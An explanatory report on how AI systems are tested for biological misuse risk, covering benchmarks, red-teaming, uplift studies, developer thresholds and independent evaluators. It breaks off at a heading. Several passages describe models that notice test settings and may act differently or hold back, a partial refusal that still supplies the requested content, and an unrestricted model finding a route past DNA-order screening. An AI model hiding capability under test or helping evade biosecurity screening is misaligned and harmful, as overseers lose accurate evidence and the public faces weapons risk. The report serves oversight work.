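# Independent and recurring assessment of AI systems for biological risk

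## How AI systems are tested for biological risk today

AI systems now do some of the work in biology, such as summarising papers, planning experiments, predicting the shapes of proteins and proposing new stretches of DNA. Most of this work poses little danger, but some of it could also help a person who wants to start an epidemic. Since about 2023, developers, government institutes and a few non-profit groups have tested some systems to see whether they can provide such help, usually just before a new model goes on sale and usually by agreement with the company that built it. Researchers disagree about whether this testing should become permanent and regular across countries, how much of it requires running the dangerous systems at all, and who should pay for it and govern it.

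### Two kinds of system and two worries

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles many kinds of task, including biology. A biological tool does specialised work, such as designing proteins or genomes, and is trained on biological data. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues also count as biological any model that can meaningfully manipulate large amounts of biological data. Read literally, that definition would include a strong general-purpose model, and the line between the two categories is not sharp. Some developers have already added chat interfaces to protein-design tools, and Pannu and colleagues report early signs that language models can help users access biological tools for complex scientific work.

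Large companies run most of the leading general-purpose models on their own servers, where they can filter requests or withdraw a model. Many biological tools come from academic groups, often as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so testing can inform a decision to withhold it only if it happens beforehand.

One worry about both kinds of system is that a patient, knowledgeable assistant might guide a novice through work that used to require training. A separate worry is that an AI system might enable highly skilled people to do something that few or none could do before. Tests of help to novices check whether a system can pass on what experts already know. It is harder to test whether a system adds to experts' knowledge, because there are no known answers to check its output against.

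The concern about misuse by skilled users is no longer purely hypothetical. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The case shows that monitoring only for novices is not enough, although a company's announcement about its own customers cannot establish how common such use is or what the scientists intended.

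Deliberately causing an epidemic involves several steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists them as forming an idea, designing an agent, acquiring materials, producing the agent, releasing it and amplifying the harm. Different people get stuck at different steps, so a test score is hard to interpret without a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and which step holds them back. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a work programme from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, better scores on a knowledge test may be poor evidence of greater risk if a person still lacks materials, hands-on skill or a laboratory. Evidence that a system can help someone recover from failed experiments may count for more, if such failures are what stops them.

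Pannu and colleagues argue for testing capabilities, such as the ability to make a pathogen spread more easily, rather than checking a system against a list of named pathogens. A list is easy to apply, but it cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet, and completing it can give testers a false sense of security. They would also give pandemic-capable agents top priority, since the harm from toxins and non-transmissible diseases is self-limiting.

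### Four kinds of test

Evaluators care about the practical skill of finding out why an experiment failed, even when the experiment is harmless, because laboratory work often goes wrong. For example, a student might try to copy a gene from baker's yeast by polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine way of multiplying a stretch of DNA, and get a blank gel where there should be a bright band. A reagent may have gone off, or the machine may have run at the wrong temperature.

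A capability evaluation tests how well a model or configured system performs specified tasks. For example, an evaluator might write descriptions of two hundred blank gels with known causes, ask a model to diagnose each one, and count the right answers. Evaluators call a fixed set of such tasks a benchmark, and they like benchmarks because a computer can run them again on the next model. The count measures how one system did on these gels under these settings. NTI points out that a model can score differently when its reasoning effort is set to "high" instead of "max", and evaluators do not always report which setting they used.

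A high score does not show that the student would get a band, because the student still has to describe the problem correctly and carry out the remedy. A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the questions were sensitive to that ability and the evaluators drew out the best the model could do. Once every new model gets 195 of the 200 questions right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A model that refuses to answer because of its safeguards gets the same score as one that cannot answer, so evaluators run many biological capability tests before the developer adds safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models that has no safeguards.

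In red-teaming, experts replace the list of questions and probe a system as a malicious user might, to find out what harmful help it can give. For example, if a developer had forbidden its model to discuss PCR, a molecular biologist would spend some days trying to get it to explain why a PCR produced a blank gel, following up on half-answers and judging whether the advice would work at the bench. If she succeeded, she would prove that the restriction can be bypassed, perhaps in a way that no benchmark author had thought of. Failure would prove little, because another expert might have succeeded, or she might have with another week. Her results would also be hard to compare from year to year, because she would have learned more in between.

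A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and access controls stop harmful help under stated conditions. With the ban on PCR still in place, testers would send the system a large batch of requests and count how many it wrongly answers. A careful tester also counts the innocent questions about yeast that the filter blocks. The result applies only to those controls in that configuration and does not measure whether the underlying model could diagnose the gel.

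Anthropic's current models show why the distinction matters. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model under two sets of rules, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and route them to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They block about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous Fable's filters did, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. Safeguard evaluations are meant to check claims like this, but a good result for Fable would not show what a vetted Mythos user can obtain.

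Testing an AI company's public product does not show whether its safety filters cover other uses of its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that for eleven months Anthropic's biology filters did not cover exchanges with its own contractors.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Among recent Claude models, the two 5.2 versions were the most likely to remark that they might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that detects a test could behave better than usual, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, or hold back its best answers, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

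An uplift study is a controlled comparison of what people achieve with and without an AI system. For example, researchers could take forty students whose gels came out blank, randomly assign half to use the model and half to use only a search engine, and count how many in each group get a band by the end of the week. Some studies take place in a lab, while others have participants work at a computer, which is cheaper but leaves out mistakes in hands-on work. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the model. Benchmarks can't provide this kind of evidence about people.

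A trial with biology undergraduates provides direct evidence only about the students, task and week it covered. Its results may be a poor guide to how much a model would help a hobbyist, and a worse guide for a professional. Small trials can also miss real effects. If a model doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%, a trial comparing two groups of twenty students would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only about half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

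Developers often use several of these methods on one model. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several question sets on virology and laboratory work. Using more methods gives a fuller picture of the system, but NTI stresses that none of them measures biological risk directly, because risk also depends on who wants to do harm and what other obstacles they face.

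### Who tests, and what a result sets off

The Frontier Model Forum compiled a list, which it calls incomplete, of public documents from 2023 and 2024 that describe or mention biological tests of AI models. Nine of its eighteen entries come from developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) and nine from outside groups, including academics, the research institute RAND, the non-profit SecureBio and the British and American government institutes. Outsiders were therefore involved from early on. But only six entries involve a controlled study of people, the most expensive kind of evidence, and five of those six come from the developers, which had products to release.

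Two years later, most testing still happens inside the companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), the report published alongside its new model, says that most evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 took place in-house. Anthropic also hires crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and it considers findings from external evaluators when deciding whether to launch a model. The outside testers for the 5.2 models before release were the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided. The METR findings that Anthropic published concern the automation of AI research, so some of a model's outside testers may not have looked at biology.

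Biological tools get far less attention. When Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2025, no third party had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. But more than a hundred people, many of them developers of such models, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release. Later that year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience began to fill the gap in third-party assessments with the Global Risk Index, which draws on published evidence.

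The large developers set thresholds in advance so that test results have agreed consequences. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High. It had no definite evidence that the system reached this threshold, but applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a pattern across several companies in 2025.

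Under this kind of rule, the developer has to show that the danger is absent. If the developer follows the rule, a test too weak to rule out the danger should lead to more caution.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the model before it.

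Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the evidence from the system card. Participants worked with the model for up to sixteen hours on set problems, one of which concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take fifteen working days, compared with 8.4 for results from an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was bad at judging which ideas were new. The fifteen-day estimate is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model would be.

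thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside can tell what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair. The definition of CB-2 has also moved. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the threshold once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the newer wording reads like a higher bar. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) the company lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among its changes of policy. Whatever the right description, the company that sells the model wrote the threshold, revised it, ran most of the tests and decided whether the results met it.

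### What "independent" and "standing" mean

How independent an assessment is depends on who chooses the tests, who pays for them and who may publish the results. An assessment can be independent in some of these respects but not others. An outside expert who is paid by the developer, runs tests the developer chose and leaves the developer to summarise the results adds skill and perhaps candour, but little independence. A government institute with its own budget and tests is more independent, though it may still need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model.

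At the far end are outside reviewers who need no consent from the developer and can write what they like, but have no access to the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 from public evidence, and urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. The reviewers could not run the tests whose results they doubted.

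Assessment is a standing practice when it recurs on a set cycle, with lasting funding and published methods, regardless of who requests it. Today's testing does recur. Anthropic alone issued system cards in April, May, September and November 2026. But the timing follows product releases, which leaves gaps because new tools or settings can change what a system does without a new release. Outsiders also need published methods to check comparisons between this year's model and last year's. Such a comparison is valid only if the testers used comparable procedures and the tasks were still hard enough to tell the models apart.

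A developer could test its own models every quarter for decades by a published method, and the assessment would be recurring but not independent. A well-funded university team could do one excellent study and then disband, in which case the assessment would be independent but not recurring.

There are four competing views on what to build next. Some want independent experts to regularly test every frontier model, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Others would monitor the whole field, including biological tools, through papers, documentation and expert opinion, without running the dangerous systems. A third group would leave testing to the developers, who know their systems best, and hold them to shared standards. A fourth would prioritize other biosecurity measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

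The disagreement is about four questions. Do test results show how large the risk is? What can monitoring detect without direct testing? Who can pay evaluators without gaining influence over their conclusions? Can countries that compete in AI and do not trust one another with secrets about biology follow the same assessment practice?

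## The case for regular independent testing of every frontier model

Supporters of independent testing want outside experts to check every frontier model for dangerous biological capabilities on a fixed schedule, using published methods. One reason they give is that results quickly go out of date. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological misuse, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By late June, OpenAI was launching a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the newer model scored about nine percentage points higher on questions that only a handful of specialists can answer.

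Slower kinds of research fall even further behind the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable of more than fifty experts, one of whom pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The first policy option the Federation offers for discussion is a rapid evaluation capability that would measure uplift and track it over time.

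A developer also has a stake in the result of its own tests. If it finds its model dangerous, it has to restrict or delay a product while its rivals keep selling theirs. Testers have to decide how hard to push a model, how to score a half-refused answer and when to stop testing, and a company can make each of these decisions in its own favour without noticing.

Outsiders already test models, but at the developers' invitation. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and that they are not obliged to act on the findings. A company that dislikes a report can also choose a different tester the following year.

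Regular testing has support in several countries. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of an unofficial dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, run by INHR, a non-profit with a Geneva office, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Fifteen organisations endorsed it, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CNAS experts helped draft it, but CNAS itself never endorses such documents.

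The signatories ask governments to require high-priority safety evaluations "to become regularized". They do not say how often the evaluations should happen, or that the testers must be independent of the developer. They do ask governments to build or oversee their own red-teaming capacity, and to use safe stand-ins where a laboratory test could create something dangerous. The document is therefore stronger evidence of agreement on regular testing than on independent testing.

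### SecureBio's three requests

SecureBio argues for regular testing by comparison with computer security. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids and hospitals. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to the model so they could repair their systems. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

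The public release of Fable two months later went worse. Officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and raised this through informal channels. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions.

SecureBio expects a similar moment in biology and thinks that improvising would be more dangerous there. A model can attack software directly, so its effect shows quickly. Biological harm also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, and a dangerous level of help is more likely to develop gradually than to cross a visible threshold, so detecting it requires ongoing measurement. SecureBio therefore asks American policymakers for three things.

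The proposal would give independent evaluators meaningful access to frontier models. The federal government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys, and developers that submit their models to testing and deal with the risks identified would receive some protection from lawsuits. This approach is easier to enact than a general licensing law because it uses powers the government already has as a customer. But it would not reach developers that don't sell to the federal government, and several makers of strong open-weight models are in China. The legal protection would also need a demanding definition of dealing with a risk, because companies would have good reason to seek out weak tests if those earned the same protection as strong ones.

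Second, SecureBio wants technical bodies and researchers to agree on a standard suite of evaluations and run them in the same configuration each time, so that scores can be compared across models and years. In April, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World-Class Bio, its test of rare specialist knowledge, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 59.7% for GPT-5.5 on the same test. A later version of the model, different settings or fewer refusals might explain the difference. It is about three quarters as large as the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a careless comparison could nearly double the apparent progress or hide most of it.

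SecureBio cites a 2026 Virginia law as a first step towards such a system. The law required a legislative commission to study "Independent Verification Organizations". Developers would volunteer their systems to these expert bodies, which would check those systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval.

SecureBio's last request is for a national standard under which unverified users do not get advanced biological capabilities by default. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos already works roughly like this, but Anthropic chose to do it and sets the terms. A national rule would need regular testing, because a capability must be measured before anyone can restrict it.

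SecureBio would gain work and influence if policymakers agreed to its proposals, which is a reason to examine them closely. It acknowledges that the proposals don't settle who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold, what should happen next, or whether some capabilities call for firm limits on access.

### One assessment from start to finish

SecureBio works to AEF-1, a standard that it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers. As SecureBio sets it out, AEF-1 makes five demands of an evaluator:

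- obtain enough access and resources to assess the model;
- minimise conflicts of interest;
- keep control of the methods and the analysis;
- describe the methods and results openly;
- protect sensitive information.

The standard binds only the evaluators who adopt it, so they have to negotiate with developers for much of what it requires.

The evaluator first negotiates which versions of the model it will see. SecureBio asks for one as close as possible to the coming product, with its tools, settings and safeguards, and another without safety filters or safety training. Safety filters are outside the model and block suspicious exchanges, while safety training teaches the model itself to refuse. For the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched off its biological filters and supplied both a launch candidate, which could still refuse, and a "railfree" version, which had no learned refusals.

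On one task, testing the railfree version revealed a capability that the launch candidate's refusal would have hidden. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tested whether the model could design sequences that would get past the screening. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. On most attempts, it identified a known way around one commercial screening algorithm, though a malicious user would find the method inconvenient in practice.

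SecureBio had run into this problem in April, when it tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the filters off but the refusals in place. On most parts of a protein-design exercise, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Some responses began with a refusal and suggested a harmless alternative, but then supplied much of what the original task required.

Once access is settled, the evaluator chooses the tests. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio kept control of the method. SecureBio used four sets of questions on biological knowledge and laboratory work, and three exercises in which the model had to plan, write code and use software. In one, it had to rebuild published biological tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82% of the original performance on average. SecureBio's own virologists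 and molecular biologists also questioned the railfree version at length. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, which can serve good or harmful ends, but that human input was still necessary because the model's judgement was poor.

Independent testers can have very little time with a model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total conversing with it, or roughly one working day each. They did not systematically try to break its safeguards, and SecureBio wrote that it was therefore uncertain whether a determined user could. In line with AEF-1, SecureBio undertakes to disclose how long it had a model and in what configurations, and to state publicly if its access was too limited for a sound judgement.

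SecureBio shows the finished report to the developer, which may identify confidential business information to remove from the public version but may not remove a result because it is unflattering. SecureBio itself removes details that could help someone cause harm, and it tells readers if any cuts materially affect the conclusions. It also discloses whether the developer contributed to its costs. According to SecureBio, publishing a separate report alongside the company's goes beyond AEF-1.

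These are SecureBio's rules, and other testers of the same model accepted tighter ones. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a railfree version and the model's raw written reasoning, which is generous access by current standards. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, so readers can take them into account, but they cannot know what METR would have written without them.

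After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations, SecureBio tested its safeguards with BioTIER, a set of several hundred prompts that experts have sorted into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's section on SecureBio's work in the GPT-5.6 system card covers the capability results but not this one, which made the separate report useful. The result applies to the limited release and may not hold for later versions. It also came too late to affect that release, which is a weakness of testing safeguards only after a model is out.

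SecureBio also prepares for repeated testing in two other ways. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the shared questions, since a model that does much better on the shared ones may have seen them in training. It also gives developers only summary scores on its private tests, so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

SecureBio already does something close to regular independent testing of models that are on the market. It says its public dashboard has scores from nine companies' models over more than three years, computed in identical configurations. A Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests into one number. SecureBio does not need developers' permission to run the dashboard, which can also show when a test has become too easy to be informative. But public models come with their safeguards on. SecureBio acknowledges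 that some newer models score below their predecessors because they refuse more, so the index can understate what a model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Only the developer can supply a version of a closed model without safeguards.

### What the government institutes add

The two best-known government institutes also rely on invitations from developers, though governments could in principle avoid this. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. Both have worked through voluntary agreements with developers, without a statute that obliges a company to hand over an unreleased model. Their staff can know about threats that a non-profit doesn't, and neither institute depends on fees from the companies it tests.

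The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested models' biological capabilities. In a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they asked the model questions about practical biological research and checked whether software tools improved its answers. More recently, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included separate sections on biological tests by SecureBio and CAISI.

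The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, develop common methods. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance on automated testing. According to UK AISI's summary, a paper by the network's Canadian member recommends that evaluators state clearly what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive material such as question sets on biological and chemical weapons. Withholding this material is sensible for security, but it means the public has to take more of a government's biological findings on trust than it would for most other tests.

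The Fable episode showed that the US Commerce Department could force a model off the market within hours but had no established process for determining beforehand whether it should. Supporters of regular testing want the government to have such a process before it next has to use that power.

### Embedded evaluators and state audits

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. At the end of the month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, encouraged companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord did not specify how these outsiders would be funded, what they could see or whom they would report to.

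Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

Anthropic was the first to act, on terms announced on 15 October and reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined cuts, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed.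 These terms are strong, but METR has not focused on biology. It has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on models acting against their developers' wishes and one on the automation of AI research.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, its evaluator for biology, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio therefore needs permission to publish in one of its most important engagements, although its own principles call for publishing independently. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, and Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

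Anthropic also named an embedded evaluator from the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will do the work. The work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, with no stated focus on biology. Anthropic pays for it directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which other evaluators objected to such commercial ties.

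OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four projects examine whether models work against their developers, whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch models that do, how good its tests of model behaviour are, and what happens inside the models during training. None of them concerns biology. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks.

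thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, can talk only to some of its staff, and have no brief to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make the same criticism. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, however good the written terms are.

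Some state legislators want to replace AI developers' voluntary commitments with legal duties. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. Neither is a programme of biological testing. An audit normally checks whether a company followed its stated procedures, so it would cover biology mainly through the developer's own safety framework, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. It could reveal that a company had skipped a promised test, but would be less suited to showing that the test was too easy. Annual audits would also be infrequent compared with model releases. A registry helps establish who is qualified to audit but doesn't specify what they examine.

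### Do outsiders have enough time and access?

Sceptics can use SecureBio's own record to argue against regular independent testing. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and about 22 hours of expert questioning, which is not enough to establish what a model can do for a skilled and patient user. A tester with so little time may miss a dangerous ability, and a reassuring report from an independent organisation could do more harm than no report, because people would believe it.

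This is a good argument against relying on brief tests, but the limits come from the terms developers offer, which can change. SecureBio had no railfree version of GPT-5.5 to report on in April, but by June it had one of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR went from short engagements to working inside Anthropic. If Anthropic can give six METR employees the same access as its own risk assessors, it could do so for a team of biologists, perhaps with stricter vetting. The remaining obstacle is trade secrets. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks, but readers may need some of the details a company considers valuable to judge the risk.

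A fixed cycle would also ease the shortage of time, because not all testing has to happen in the week before a launch. An evaluator with long-term funding can write its questions and recruit its experts in advance, then run the quick tests as soon as a new model arrives. It can run slower studies, such as uplift studies with people in a laboratory, on models already in use. The results would always be somewhat out of date, but they would show whether the quick tests had been broadly correct. For closed models, the evaluator would need to keep access to a version without guardrails after release, which current arrangements tied to a launch do not guarantee.

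Outsiders also have advantages. They can put the same questions to models from competing companies, and they can use questions that no developer has seen. With enough access, they could also look for failures outside the model, such as the gap in Anthropic's biology filters for its contractors, which by Constantin's account left roughly 50,000 people with unfiltered access. No benchmark would have revealed the gap, because the fault was in where the company had applied its filters. An evaluator who could inspect the company's systems might have found it sooner, which is the best reason to extend embedded evaluation to biology.

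The scarcity of experts is harder to solve. Few people both know enough virology to judge whether a model's advice would work and have weeks to spend testing one, and companies release new models every few months. The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for developers, recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate". The French government's institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, tells evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test would inform. Both positions are hard to reconcile with testing every frontier model in depth. A workable policy would be to run the quick tests on every model and reserve the experts for those whose scores jump, whose developers propose to loosen the safeguards, or whose weights are about to become public.

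## The case for monitoring from published evidence

Quick tests of every frontier model would still leave out nearly all biological tools. Research groups in dozens of countries build these tools, and to test them all, an evaluator would have to learn to operate hundreds of programs that have little in common.

Some researchers therefore want to start with literature-based risk assessment, in which experts judge a tool from published papers, documentation and conversations with specialists instead of running it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, was promoting this approach by May 2024. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, Smith, Rose and colleagues asked the government's science department to review the whole range of biological tools this way, and to do so regularly. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled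 Biological Tools*, a post for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, John Halstead calls such recurring reviews "a natural first step" for governments.

Someone who assesses a tool from published papers does not need the developer's permission. The assessor can therefore set the timetable and avoid the negotiations over access that limit SecureBio and METR. But the assessor sees only what others choose to publish. Little is published about a company's next general-purpose model before its release, so CLTR and Halstead propose this approach for biological tools and do not present it as a replacement for testing frontier models.

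### Too many kinds of tool for one test

An evaluator can ask every chatbot the same questions, because every chatbot accepts a typed question and returns a typed answer. Biological tools have no such common format. One takes the outline of a protein and proposes amino-acid sequences that would fold into it, another joins short stretches of DNA into a whole genome, and a third plans experiments for a laboratory robot. The CLTR team's companion post, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, points out that a test of whether a protein-design tool could design new toxins would be useless for a genome-assembly tool, which does not design proteins.

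Each tool also takes skill to use. If a tester gets poor results from an unfamiliar program, the program may be weak or the tester may have set it up badly. A fair test of fifty tools could require specialists in most of them.

Testing only the riskiest tools requires first identifying them, and the shortcuts that work for general-purpose models work badly for biological tools. Governments have often picked out general-purpose models by computing power, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Smith and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations.

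When Halstead was writing, a US executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10²³ operations. AlphaFold 2 used about 3% of that. Halstead found at most three public models above that threshold. The US government revoked the order in January 2025, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon on AI and biology. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is more than three thousand times what AlphaFold 2 used.

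A lower threshold would cover more tools, but many of them would be harmless, because the size of a training run does not indicate what the finished tool is for. Halstead treats it as an open question how well computing power predicts the capability and risk of biological tools, now or in future.

Picking out tools by their developer is no easier. With chatbots, a regulator can watch a handful of companies. Halstead argues that biological tools are cheap enough for many research groups to build, that more groups will be able to build them as computing gets cheaper, and that a group facing strict rules in one country could move to another. Even finding out which country a tool comes from takes work. Manlangit and colleagues took a public dataset of 361 protein-engineering models and assigned 103 of them to a country by hand, using the address of each paper's corresponding author. Forty-two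 were American and eleven were British.

It is also unclear which biological abilities matter most, since different groups get stuck at different steps. Smith and colleagues suggest that a poorly equipped group might gain most from a tool that saves materials and laboratory time, while a well-funded group might gain most from one that helps with original design. Until threat models improve, an evaluator who tests only one kind of tool may be testing the wrong kind.

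Reviewing the published papers on a tool costs much less than testing it, so a review can cover the whole field without first deciding where the danger is. CLTR wants the review to guide any testing. If the papers give reason for concern about one type of tool but are inconclusive, experts would red-team a few examples. If they found something harmful, they would turn it into an automated test to run on later tools of that type. If a later tool's score was worrying, the experts would return to probe related abilities.

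CLTR therefore favors starting with published evidence, and leaves room for direct tests where that evidence is not enough. Where it is enough for a decision, Smith and colleagues think the extra expense and danger of a test are unlikely to be justified.

### How a test can create the danger it looks for

Testing whether a chatbot can pass on what experts already know produces no new dangerous knowledge. But Halstead points out that a test of a biological tool may have to establish whether the tool can produce dangerous information that nobody had before. The testers could therefore end up with the design for a new and deadly virus.

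The testers would also not know whether the design worked. A program can assign high confidence to a design that fails in a living cell, and to find out, someone would have to build the virus and study it. Halstead considers this likely to be too dangerous and too expensive. Testing only on a computer would avoid that danger, but an unproven design is poor evidence for or against a biological risk.

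To test whether a tool can complete a step in weapons development, an evaluator has to describe that step precisely enough for the tool to attempt it. Smith and colleagues warn that the test itself could then help someone carry out the step. According to Halstead, many developers of biological tools have also said that evaluations need precautions "to avoid creating roadmaps for misuse".

The argument is strong for new designs of dangerous agents, but it does not apply to every test. A tester can often use a harmless stand-in, as the INHR recommendations propose, and ask a tool to redesign an enzyme from baker's yeast instead of a protein from a virus. A tester can also compare a tool's predictions with published measurements, which creates no new organism. Such tests give indirect evidence about dangerous uses, because a tool that does well with yeast may do badly with viruses, but they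 are not hazardous in the way Halstead describes.

Reviewing published papers is safer than testing AI systems, but it still carries some risk. Each paper in a review may be harmless by itself, but a ranked list of the most worrying tools, with reasons, would save a malicious reader a lot of work. Such a list is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Halstead therefore argues that governments should not publish the results of these reviews. His advice is prudent, but it conflicts with calls to publish methods and results so that outsiders can check an assessment.

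### How the Global Risk Index works

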